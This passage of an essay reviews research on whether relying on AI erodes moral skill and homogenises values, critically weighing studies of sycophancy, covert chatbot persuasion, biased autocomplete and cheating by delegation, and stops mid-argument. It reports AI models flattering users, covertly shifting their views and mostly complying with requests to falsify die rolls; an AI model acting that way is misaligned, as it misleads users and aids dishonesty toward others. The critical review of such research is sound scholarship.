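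The participants with AI had missed practice that the others got, and some of them may have lost patience, but they would not have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of persistence. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. And people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do alone. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day, or whether daily use would make it stronger or weaker.

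Neither the endoscopy studies nor these experiments measured moral skill. They tested tasks with definite right answers, such as detecting a growth or solving a fraction problem. The persistence result is perhaps the more relevant of the two, because a hard moral decision often requires someone to keep thinking about an uncomfortable question for days. A person used to instant answers might settle it too soon, but this is a guess.

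Direct evidence of harm is limited even for ordinary thinking. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) looked for documented harms from screens, smartphones, AI and other digital technology. They gathered 584 empirical papers, of which 21 were about AI. Those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports, and nearly all of them studied adults or university students. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the papers, and their keyword searches ended in August 2025, so they missed the newest experiments. They reviewed research on cognition in general, so most of these papers probably bear on moral skill only indirectly.

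The review also gives a reason not to treat the gap in evidence as cause for alarm. Some writers once predicted that heavy use of digital media would cause "digital dementia", but Žnidarič and colleagues note that later overviews found this fear vastly overstated and the overall effect on cognitive performance often trivial.

### Losing a skill and never having had it

Moral deskilling covers both losing a skill and failing to acquire one. The two differ in how bad they are and how easily people can repair them. A 50-year-old manager who starts handing difficult conversations to a chatbot has 20 years of practice at them. She can tell when its advice is poor, and if she lost access to it, she would be rusty for a while. A 23-year-old manager who has used it since her first day has nothing to compare its advice with, and she may not know that she lacks the skill. Ke and colleagues, writing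 about medical students in 2026, call this failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling".

Children have the most to lose, since they are only beginning to form the habits that adults later examine and revise. If Curzer is right, they also depend on parents and teachers to notice their bad traits, because these adults mostly step in only when they see one. Suppose a 13-year-old girl is unkind to a friend and has a chatbot write her apology. The apology is generous and well judged, and her parents are pleased. But she has missed a chance to practice apologizing, and nobody who could have helped her finds out that she isn't sorry.

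Studies of learners who use AI have mixed results. The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six endoscopists and report that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. The tools may explain the difference, because the endoscopy software marks a spot and leaves the trainee to examine it, while GPT-4 can solve the whole problem. None of these studies is about moral learning, and Žnidarič and colleagues report that there is hardly any research on AI and children's thinking of any kind.

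### The case for an AI adviser

Many philosophers think AI could make people better at moral decisions. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor". A user would tell it what she values, and it would work out what those values imply in her situation, using far more information than any human expert could process. Erler and Müller (2025) discuss this proposal in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*. They also discuss an earlier one by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, in which the AI would monitor the user's body and surroundings as well, and warn her of likely biases. It might tell the woman with the pension problem that she has slept four hours and is still angry with her brother about the funeral. She would then see more of what matters, including something about herself she had overlooked.

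An adviser of this kind starts from the user's values, so it is less help to someone whose values are bad. It also does much of the weighing for the user. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI that would question its users, as Socrates did, instead of advising them. It might ask the woman why family loyalty counts for less when money is involved, or whether she would say the same if she had kept the pension herself. She would reach her own conclusion and get more practice than if she had thought about it alone. If the design worked, it would be a clear case of moral upskilling.

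Defenders of AI advice can also argue that deferring to a better adviser is no fault. A patient who follows her doctor's advice is not shirking, and it would be odd to admire her for treating herself. The argument is stronger when a worse decision would harm other people. If a hospital manager must choose which patients to treat first, and an adviser reliably chooses more fairly than he does, the patients could reasonably resent him for practising his judgement on them.

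A defender of moral skill can accept all this about the manager and still make two replies. First, moral advice has no clear benchmark, so the manager needs his own judgement to know that the adviser is better. Second, people expect someone who makes a grave decision to be able to explain it. If a patient's daughter asks why her mother had to wait, a manager who can only repeat what the software gave him has not really answered her. These replies suggest that he should keep enough skill to question the better adviser, though they do not show that he should ignore it.

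Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource, so it matters where people use it. A ward sister who lets software draw up a fair holiday rota has more attention left for a dying patient's family. But Eisikovits and Feldman think people build their judgement by making routine decisions, and drawing up a rota is one of them. Whether delegation helps depends on whether skill at hard cases comes from practice on easy ones, and nobody seems to have tested that for moral decisions. If skill does develop that way, the same software could benefit an experienced ward sister, who already has the skill, and harm her successor, who would have had less practice before her first hard case.

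The effects of earlier tools partly support the optimists. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that writing and calculation aids often led people to reorganise and specialise their mental work, without any general decline. They see the danger in unstructured delegation, where people let AI evaluate things for them without taking on a new role. They also think the precedents are imperfect, because generative AI can explain, compare and recommend, which earlier tools mostly left to people.

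### Theodore and his adviser

Erler and Müller test these ideas on an imaginary man called Theodore. At first he wants to invest his savings for retirement but not to learn how investing works. He hands most decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and spends his time on things he finds more rewarding. His investment skills never develop, and Erler and Müller see nothing to criticise in this.

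Then they give Theodore a moral adviser on his phone. It goes wherever he goes, and he always accepts its advice without hesitation. Some philosophers would deny that he has stopped reasoning about morality. According to the extended mind thesis, an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind. The philosopher Andy Clark requires that the person can rely on having the object, typically uses it, can easily access it when he needs it, and more or less automatically accepts what it gives him. Theodore's adviser meets these conditions, so one could argue that its reasoning counts as his.

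Erler and Müller note that this defence depends on a controversial thesis. It also has the awkward consequence that if Theodore began to check the adviser's advice, the adviser would count less as part of his mind, because it qualifies partly through his unquestioning acceptance. And if the company that runs the adviser updated it overnight, he would wake up with different moral judgement and might not notice. Users of AI companions have already complained about changes of this kind, but they could tell that something had happened.

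Erler and Müller think that deferring to an AI adviser on moral decisions is different from deferring on investments. Someone who always deferred on weighty moral choices, and could only repeat the adviser's reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of himself. But they don't think he has to give up the adviser. He could ask it for its justification, think about that carefully and sometimes overrule it. He could also have it remind him of his charitable goals, or warn him when he is too tired to decide well. In each case he would still weigh the decision himself. He would lose that practice if he only asked what to do, or read the justification merely to have something to tell other people.

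The second experiment by Liu and colleagues gives this distinction some support, although it was about fractions. Participants who had mainly asked the AI for hints or clarification solved 76% of the final problems, almost the same share as people who had worked without it. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%. The groups had scored about equally at the start, but participants had chosen how to use the AI, so other differences between them might explain the gap. Bastani and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor harmed students' later performance less than the ordinary version did.

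People do not necessarily use AI in ways that build their skills. Of the participants whom Liu and colleagues let use the AI as they liked, 27% said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification, and 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. The participants had no reason to care about fractions, and they might take more trouble over a decision about a brother. But such a decision is also much more unpleasant to think about, which makes it more tempting to hand over to an AI.

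## What studies of AI users show about moral judgement

Studies of colonoscopies and fraction problems provide only indirect evidence about moral judgement. Other researchers have studied it more directly, by examining how wrong people think an act is before and after they talk to a chatbot, whether they intend to apologise after a quarrel, or how honest they are when a machine does the reporting for them. The results mostly concern the part of premise (2) about moral beliefs, though some also concern what people notice and how they act.

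### A chatbot with orders to persuade

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. The scale ran from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. Four of the conversations were about the act itself. The other four, the controls, were about harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts a third time.

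In the conversations about the acts, the researchers instructed the chatbot to push the participant's rating without admitting it. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating points, such as the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure he was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot brought up aggravating ones, such as foreseeable harm. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. The mean ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed.

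| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Push towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Fewer people appear in the strict row because many never gave a rating below 5.

The chatbot had much less effect on participants' ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. Pushing participants towards leniency did not significantly change these ratings, and pushing them towards strictness did so only at the two-week follow-up. So a participant might decide that the manager's favouritism was less wrong than she had thought but still want him punished as much as before. This may be because, as Teng and colleagues point out, their instructions to the chatbot mentioned only the immorality ratings. Or the conversations may have changed how people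 used the rating scale more than what they valued.

The design is also vulnerable to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to be followed by more typical ones. Suppose a participant would normally give the manager's favouritism a 6, but her own boss has just annoyed her and she gives it an 8. If someone asks her again later, she will probably give a number closer to 6, whatever she has talked about in between. The chatbot always pushed high first ratings down and low ones up, which is where they would tend to drift anyway. The main index of persuasion makes this worse because it counts any move towards the middle as a success for the persuading chatbot, but lets rises and falls cancel out in the control conversations.

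In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues split the control acts by their first rating, to compare high-rated acts the chatbot had argued about with high-rated acts it had not. During the five-minute conversation, only the ratings of the acts it had argued about changed significantly. The immediate effect is therefore probably real, although in the lenient direction the difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.045). Over the next two weeks, the high-rated control acts fell as well, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the same pattern would appear if the control acts were falling just as far, only later. Ruling that out would require comparing the total change from first rating to last in both groups, which they do not report. The evidence that the changes lasted is therefore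 weaker than the paper's title suggests.

They also infer that participants did not notice the manipulation, because participants found the persuading chatbot and the control chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. This inference is weak, because people can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it.

Even a larger experiment without these problems would show only that people can be swayed by a chatbot instructed to move their ratings, as this one was. A chatbot without such instructions might not push people in any consistent direction. A changed rating is also not always a failure of judgement. Jurors often think less harshly of a defendant after hearing the defence, which is partly why courts hear it.

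### Help with the wording

AI can influence people's moral views even when nobody asks it for a moral opinion. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants. Participants wrote about a social issue while an AI writing assistant offered to complete their sentences with suggestions that the researchers had biased towards one side. The issues included whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, and most participants had not noticed the bias.

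Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a short news summary, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. People may well persuade themselves by writing down a view as if it were their own, which is the usual explanation. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* supports this by reporting that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. But self-persuasion through writing cannot explain a change in someone who rejected the suggestions. Perhaps merely seeing one side's arguments appear repeatedly makes them come to mind more easily.

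The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in their attitudes. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because earlier research had found that either can protect people against misinformation. If the result holds up, knowing that an assistant is biased is not enough to protect people's opinions.

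The experiments extend earlier work by Maurice Jakesch, one of the co-authors. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. The effect has therefore appeared in several experiments on several topics, though researchers from the same circle ran all of them.

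These samples are much larger than the one in Hong Kong, and the direction of the push did not depend on participants' first rating. But the researchers again biased the AI on purpose, and they measured attitudes soon after the writing task. A commercial assistant may lean one way on the death penalty, but probably less consistently. Still, the experiments extend the concern to help with writing. Someone who uses AI to draft a letter to a newspaper about prisoners' voting rights may think she is relying on it only for the wording, but her opinion may also change somewhat.

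### Sycophancy

One well-documented bias of ordinary chatbots is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Early research looked at agreement with users' factual claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a broader kind, in which a chatbot affirms the user's conduct or self-image. For example, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, the chatbot may flatter her by contradicting her and saying that she did what was right for her.

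Cheng and colleagues first gave 11 AI models requests for advice and descriptions of harmful conduct. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the verdict had gone against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. When given statements about problematic acts, including lying and forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

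For the Reddit posts, the models had to give a bare verdict for or against the writer. For the other two sets, the rates leave out replies that neither explicitly endorsed nor rejected the user's actions. On the general advice questions, this left a median of 885 of 3,027 replies per model. Some of the excluded replies were neutral, but others endorsed the user implicitly, for instance by answering the question without commenting on the user's actions. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and later models may behave differently.

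They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half the participants, and as the opposite for the other half (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

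In the live experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher than the others on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

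One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. For example, a woman might leave an old friend off the guest list for her birthday. A chatbot that tells her she is entitled to choose her own guests may be right, but if it never mentions how the friend felt when she saw the photographs, the woman may not think about it either. Noticing such feelings is part of moral skill. The analysis was exploratory, though, and does not show that the missing perspective caused the reluctance to apologise.

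Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and in the live experiment said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or honest. People who ask for advice often want an outside view, and these participants may have thought they had received one.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that condemned the user, and had no neutral one. Flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism may have made them more willing, and the experiments cannot separate the two effects. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. It is also unclear who was in the right in the live experiment, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts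 and heard only the participant's account. The critical chatbot may therefore have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

It is also unclear how much the effect depends on AI. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but sycophancy changed their judgements about as much in both cases. AI may therefore make a difference mainly by supplying more flattery than people do, and at any hour. Even that depends on which people AI is compared with. The human replies in the first study came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, whereas someone close to the woman, such as her sister, might have taken her side as readily as the chatbot did.

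### Letting a machine cheat

AI can also change how people act without first changing what they believe. In a standard test of honesty, participants roll a die in private and report the result, earning more money for higher numbers. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave 597 Americans ten rolls each and paid one cent per point. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants gave it instructions.

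| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, those in the three machine groups could either delegate or report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern.

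Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily people could avoid admitting to themselves that they were cheating. To cheat with a rule, a participant has to spell out that a roll of 2 should become a 6. With the dial, she only has to say that she cares about profit, and the machine works out the rest. This explanation fits the steep drop at the bottom of the table better than the drop from 95% to 75%, because someone who writes a dishonest rule has been as explicit as someone who lies in person. The researchers had not expected the drop to 75%. The results for the dial may also overstate the dishonesty somewhat, since the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating.

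The results were milder when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most chatbot users do. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to, so talking to a chatbot did not in itself seem to bring out more dishonesty. A closer match for the dial might be an AI agent that is given a broad goal, such as getting a good price for a used car, and decides for itself what to tell buyers.

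The bigger difference was in how the agents responded. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying. The machines, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective ones named the specific form of cheating, which is impractical to do for every possible task. Newer models may refuse more often. A further experiment used a tax-evasion task, which is closer to real life.

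People hold one another responsible partly by refusing to help with wrongdoing. An accountant who refuses to file a false return, for example, prevents a fraud and also makes her client face what he asked for. If he uses software that follows his instructions, he may never have to face it.

Delegation affected moral behaviour long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose someone to divide money on their behalf tended to pick whoever gave away least. But the paper itself reports that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation seems to depend on the task and on how people give their instructions.

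None of this shows that anyone's moral beliefs changed. The self-image explanation even depends on their beliefs staying the same, because participants who no longer thought lying was wrong would have had no reason to prefer a vague instruction to an explicit one.

### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines how AI affects people in ordinary use, rather than under the controlled conditions of an experiment. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of distortion. The case of the woman with the pension problem can illustrate them.

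- Reality distortion means that a conversation leads the user to false beliefs. The chatbot might confirm her suspicion that her brother has been plotting against her for years.
- Value judgement distortion means that the user ends up with moral judgements that are not authentically her own. She might ask whether her brother is a bad person and adopt the answer.
- Action distortion means that the user acts in a way that does not fit her values. She might send her brother a message that the chatbot wrote, word for word, though she would never have put it so coldly.

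The researchers could not observe what users were thinking, so they mainly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, they checked whether users handed their moral questions to the chatbot, and for actions, whether users handed over decisions or messages that involved their values. An AI model rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe.

Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common kind, with severe potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Such rates can still affect many people. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

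The risk was concentrated in conversations where moral questions are most likely to come up. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

In conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgement distortion, the most common pattern was the chatbot judging someone's character, usually that of a person in the user's life. Users almost always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them. When a chatbot calls a husband a narcissist, its answer is typically based only on his wife's account, whereas a mutual friend might also remember his side.

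The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, and found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages drafted by the AI and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case of actual value judgement distortion, but their method was poorly suited to finding one. It depended on users expressing regret in the same conversation, and someone who had fully adopted a chatbot's moral view would have nothing to regret.

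To study change over time, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics cannot explain all of the increase. The researchers could not identify the cause. Anthropic released new models around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

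Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with potential for distortion. They gave far fewer when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but again more than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Apparently, they disliked being steered once they regretted the result, but could not object to a belief they did not realise was false.

These preferences matter because companies train chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare or rate replies, and the company trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices. It then tunes the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Cheng and colleagues argue that if people prefer flattery, this process will produce more of it, and probably already has. *Who's in Charge?* offers a partial test. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to draw out replies that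 would take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select among them. The selected replies were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as the replies as a whole, so the preference model neither strongly encouraged the problem nor did much to prevent it. The test used invented prompts and only one company's model, and a reply can take over someone's judgement without flattering them.

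Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic. The company was therefore studying its own product and had a commercial interest in low numbers, although it also published unfavourable findings. Outsiders cannot check the conversations, but the researchers published their definitions and rating prompts, so other companies could repeat the analysis. The ratings are also imprecise. The AI's rating was within one level of a human rater's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels.

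The idea of distortion also rests on the researchers' view that people must discover their values for themselves, so a chatbot that replaces a user's moral judgement with its own risks disempowering her even if its advice is well-intentioned. Someone who thinks moral questions have better and worse answers might object that a cruel man who adopts a chatbot's kinder view has improved. The researchers' definition also covers what happens in a given situation, but not whether the user's abilities decline. The ratings would not show whether a user who asked for a verdict every day for a year could still reach her own.

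### How far this supports premises (1) and (2)

Premise (1), that many people rely on AI for choices with moral content, looks fairly secure. Surveys had shown that many people ask AI for personal advice, and in the Claude conversations some users ask for moral verdicts and accept the answers. But the same data suggest that people rarely hand over their moral judgement entirely. The evidence does not yet support a stronger reading of premise (1), that many people have stopped deciding for themselves.

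The best evidence for premise (2) concerns short-term changes in belief. People's opinions move towards the view a biased writing assistant favours, and their view of a quarrel depends on whether a chatbot takes their side. The experiments on sycophancy come closest to ordinary use, because Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. In the other experiments on belief, the researchers chose which way to shift people's views, so the results are weak evidence of how everyday use would change them.

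The claim about skill has much less support. None of these researchers tested whether people who had used AI became worse at moral judgement without it. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss their dilemmas for a year with a chatbot, with a friend or with nobody. They could then give everyone new cases to judge alone, and see what each person noticed and how well they weighed it.

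The year matters because the effects found so far come from a few minutes of contact with AI, and the longest follow-up in these experiments on moral views was about two weeks. With repeated use, the effects might add up, or people might get used to flattery and discount it. *Who's in Charge?* cites two longer trials of AI use, but they measured psychological and social well-being, not moral judgement, and neither found a clear long-term benefit.

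The comparison with a friend matters because human advisers also flatter, persuade and get things wrong. Teng and colleagues suggest that chatbots' influence may last longer than other people's, because an earlier experiment found that conformity to others' opinions fades within about three days. But nobody in their experiment discussed the ruler or the promotion with another person. If talking to a friend would have changed the ratings just as much, the worry about AI would have to depend on how often people consult it, or on many people getting the same advice.

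Researchers would also need better measures than a single rating, which doesn't show how someone reached a judgement. Two people might both give the manager's favouritism a 7, even if one has thought about the colleague who deserved the promotion and wondered whether the manager felt pressure from his family, while the other just remembers that a chatbot called it quite serious.

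## Whether changed values would spread and become hard to reverse

Premise (3) is that changes in moral skill and belief would spread through the population and be hard to reverse. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman that loyalty to a brother matters less than she used to think. Her relatives can still argue with her, and she may change her mind back, but she is less likely to hear the other side if chatbots have persuaded most of them too. The usual argument for this premise starts from a feedback loop between people and AI models.

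### How people and models shape each other

A language model learns from text that people have written and from people's ratings of its replies. Its users absorb some of what it writes, and companies then train later models on those users' writing and ratings. Suppose chatbots lean slightly towards advising people to report relatives who commit fraud. Some users take the advice and defend it on forums, and others rate it highly. The next model learns from those posts and ratings that people approve of reporting relatives, so it gives that advice a little more often.

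*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) distinguishes this loop from model collapse, in which models get worse from training on other models' output. A company can guard against model collapse by keeping old human text, filtering out machine text or paying people to write more. None of this helps if the people who write the new text have already changed. The printing press created a similar loop, because it influenced what people thought and therefore what was worth printing. But that loop took generations and left a public record, while conversations with chatbots are mostly private.

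The change could also reach people who never use AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research showing that words typical of chatbots have become more common in podcasts. This shows that AI can influence how people speak as well as how they write, though it doesn't show that their values have changed. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a population who message one another through a biased AI system, and finds that the bias grows as people exchange opinions.

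The loop is often thought to cause homogenisation, a fall in the variety of views or expression across a population. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review the evidence in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* and argue that models favour common phrases and ideas over rare ones because they learn to predict the most likely next word, and that training on human feedback narrows the range further. The result is skewed towards English speakers, rich countries and well-off people, because the training data over-represent them.

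In one experiment, Indian participants received an AI's suggestions while writing about subjects such as food. Their essays became more like those of American participants and lost details such as local rituals. In another, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the ideas were less varied across the group. Writing style has also become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. These studies mostly measured style and ideas, so they are only indirect evidence that people's moral views are converging.

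### The lock-in hypothesis

Value lock-in is a state in which a population's values have become very hard to change. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop between people and AI models could produce it. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how often families reconcile after one member reports another for fraud. In every round, each person gets a new piece of unreliable evidence, such as what happened to a cousin, and combines it with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then combines everyone's estimates and announces the result. Some evidence is counted twice because each person treats the AI's estimate as independent, although it already includes her own earlier estimate. When she passes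 her new estimate back to the AI, it counts the earlier one again.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. Let N be the number of participants, including the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. A belief that goes from the people to the AI and back returns with its weight multiplied by

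(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is 1 or less, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is greater than 1, old beliefs gain weight faster than new evidence comes in, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, the number exceeds 1 if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

That condition may not be met even with a billion users because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, trust tends to fall as a group grows. A poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. The theorem also doesn't specify how wrong the group ends up, so the group could be very confident about an estimate that is only slightly off. And the people in the model never talk to one another or realise that the AI has been learning from them. If they did, they could give its estimate less weight.

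Applying the model to values is a further step. How often families reconcile is a fact, and evidence about cousins bears on it, but whether a sister ought to report her brother may have no answer that people can measure in this way. The model is therefore most relevant where a moral view depends partly on facts.

For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had the small model GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Two of the four topics were whether a shrinking population is good for future generations and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her own ideals by not retiring. The same model played a trusted authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. Over many rounds of consultation, opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. Opinions on Ginsburg started in two camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds.

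This shows that the mechanism can work in ordinary language, but we can learn little about people from it, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. Language models may also agree too readily. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of diversity in simulated opinions, cites research finding that language models tend to seek consensus unless instructed otherwise. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks of AI systems lost variety as they revised stories, while networks that mixed people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and variety.

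### Fewer topics after each new version

For their analysis of real conversations, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They used AI to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and general subjects near the trunk. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. A large branch means the two concepts have little in common.

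Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues had enough data to examine three occasions when the site switched to a new version of either model, and the trend in diversity bent downwards after each one. Other measures of diversity gave similar results for two of the switches and mixed results for the third.

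They looked for a bend because most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, should not take effect on exactly the day of a switch. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six versions of this analysis pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

Several things other than the feedback loop could explain the fall.

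- A new version may be better at some tasks or decline more questions about politics, so users bring it different questions. This would begin on the day of the switch and needn't involve the model having learned anything from its users.
- An election or a war might get everyone asking about the same subject at around the same time.
- Users may have divided their questions differently between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or taken some of them to another company's chatbot. Qiu and colleagues doubt that rivals explain the bends, because their releases did not coincide with the switches.

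Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why diversity fell. Even if new versions caused the fall, the study would not show that they did so because they were trained on data from people whom earlier versions had influenced, as the loop requires.

The measure also tracks the subjects people bring up rather than their opinions on them. A thousand users who argued about abortion from every side would look much alike. Users who all agreed with one another would still look diverse if they asked about abortion, tax and prayer. The study is therefore better evidence about what people discuss with chatbots than about what they value.

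### A small model of disagreement

A simpler model, with invented numbers, illustrates what lock-in would depend on. Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be to report a brother for fraud. Their ratings have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 20, so the variance, the square of this, is 400. They all consult the same AI, whose advice corresponds to a rating of 60. In each round, everyone moves 5% of the way from their own rating to the AI's. A woman at 30 moves to 31.5 and her aunt at 70 moves to 69.5, so the gap between them also shrinks by 5%, from 40 points to 38.

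If everyone moves a fraction a of the way in each round, each gap is multiplied by (1 − a) and the variance by (1 − a)². With a = 0.05, about 13% of the variance remains after 20 rounds. The woman moves by at most 1.5 points in any one round, which she would probably not notice.

But people also form new opinions. They quarrel, read novels, have children and get cheated by people they trusted. Suppose this adds new disagreement with a variance of s² in each round, independent of what people thought before. The variance then settles at

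s² / (1 − (1 − a)²),

which is greater than zero whenever s is. The table shows the resulting standard deviation for a = 0.05, starting from 20.

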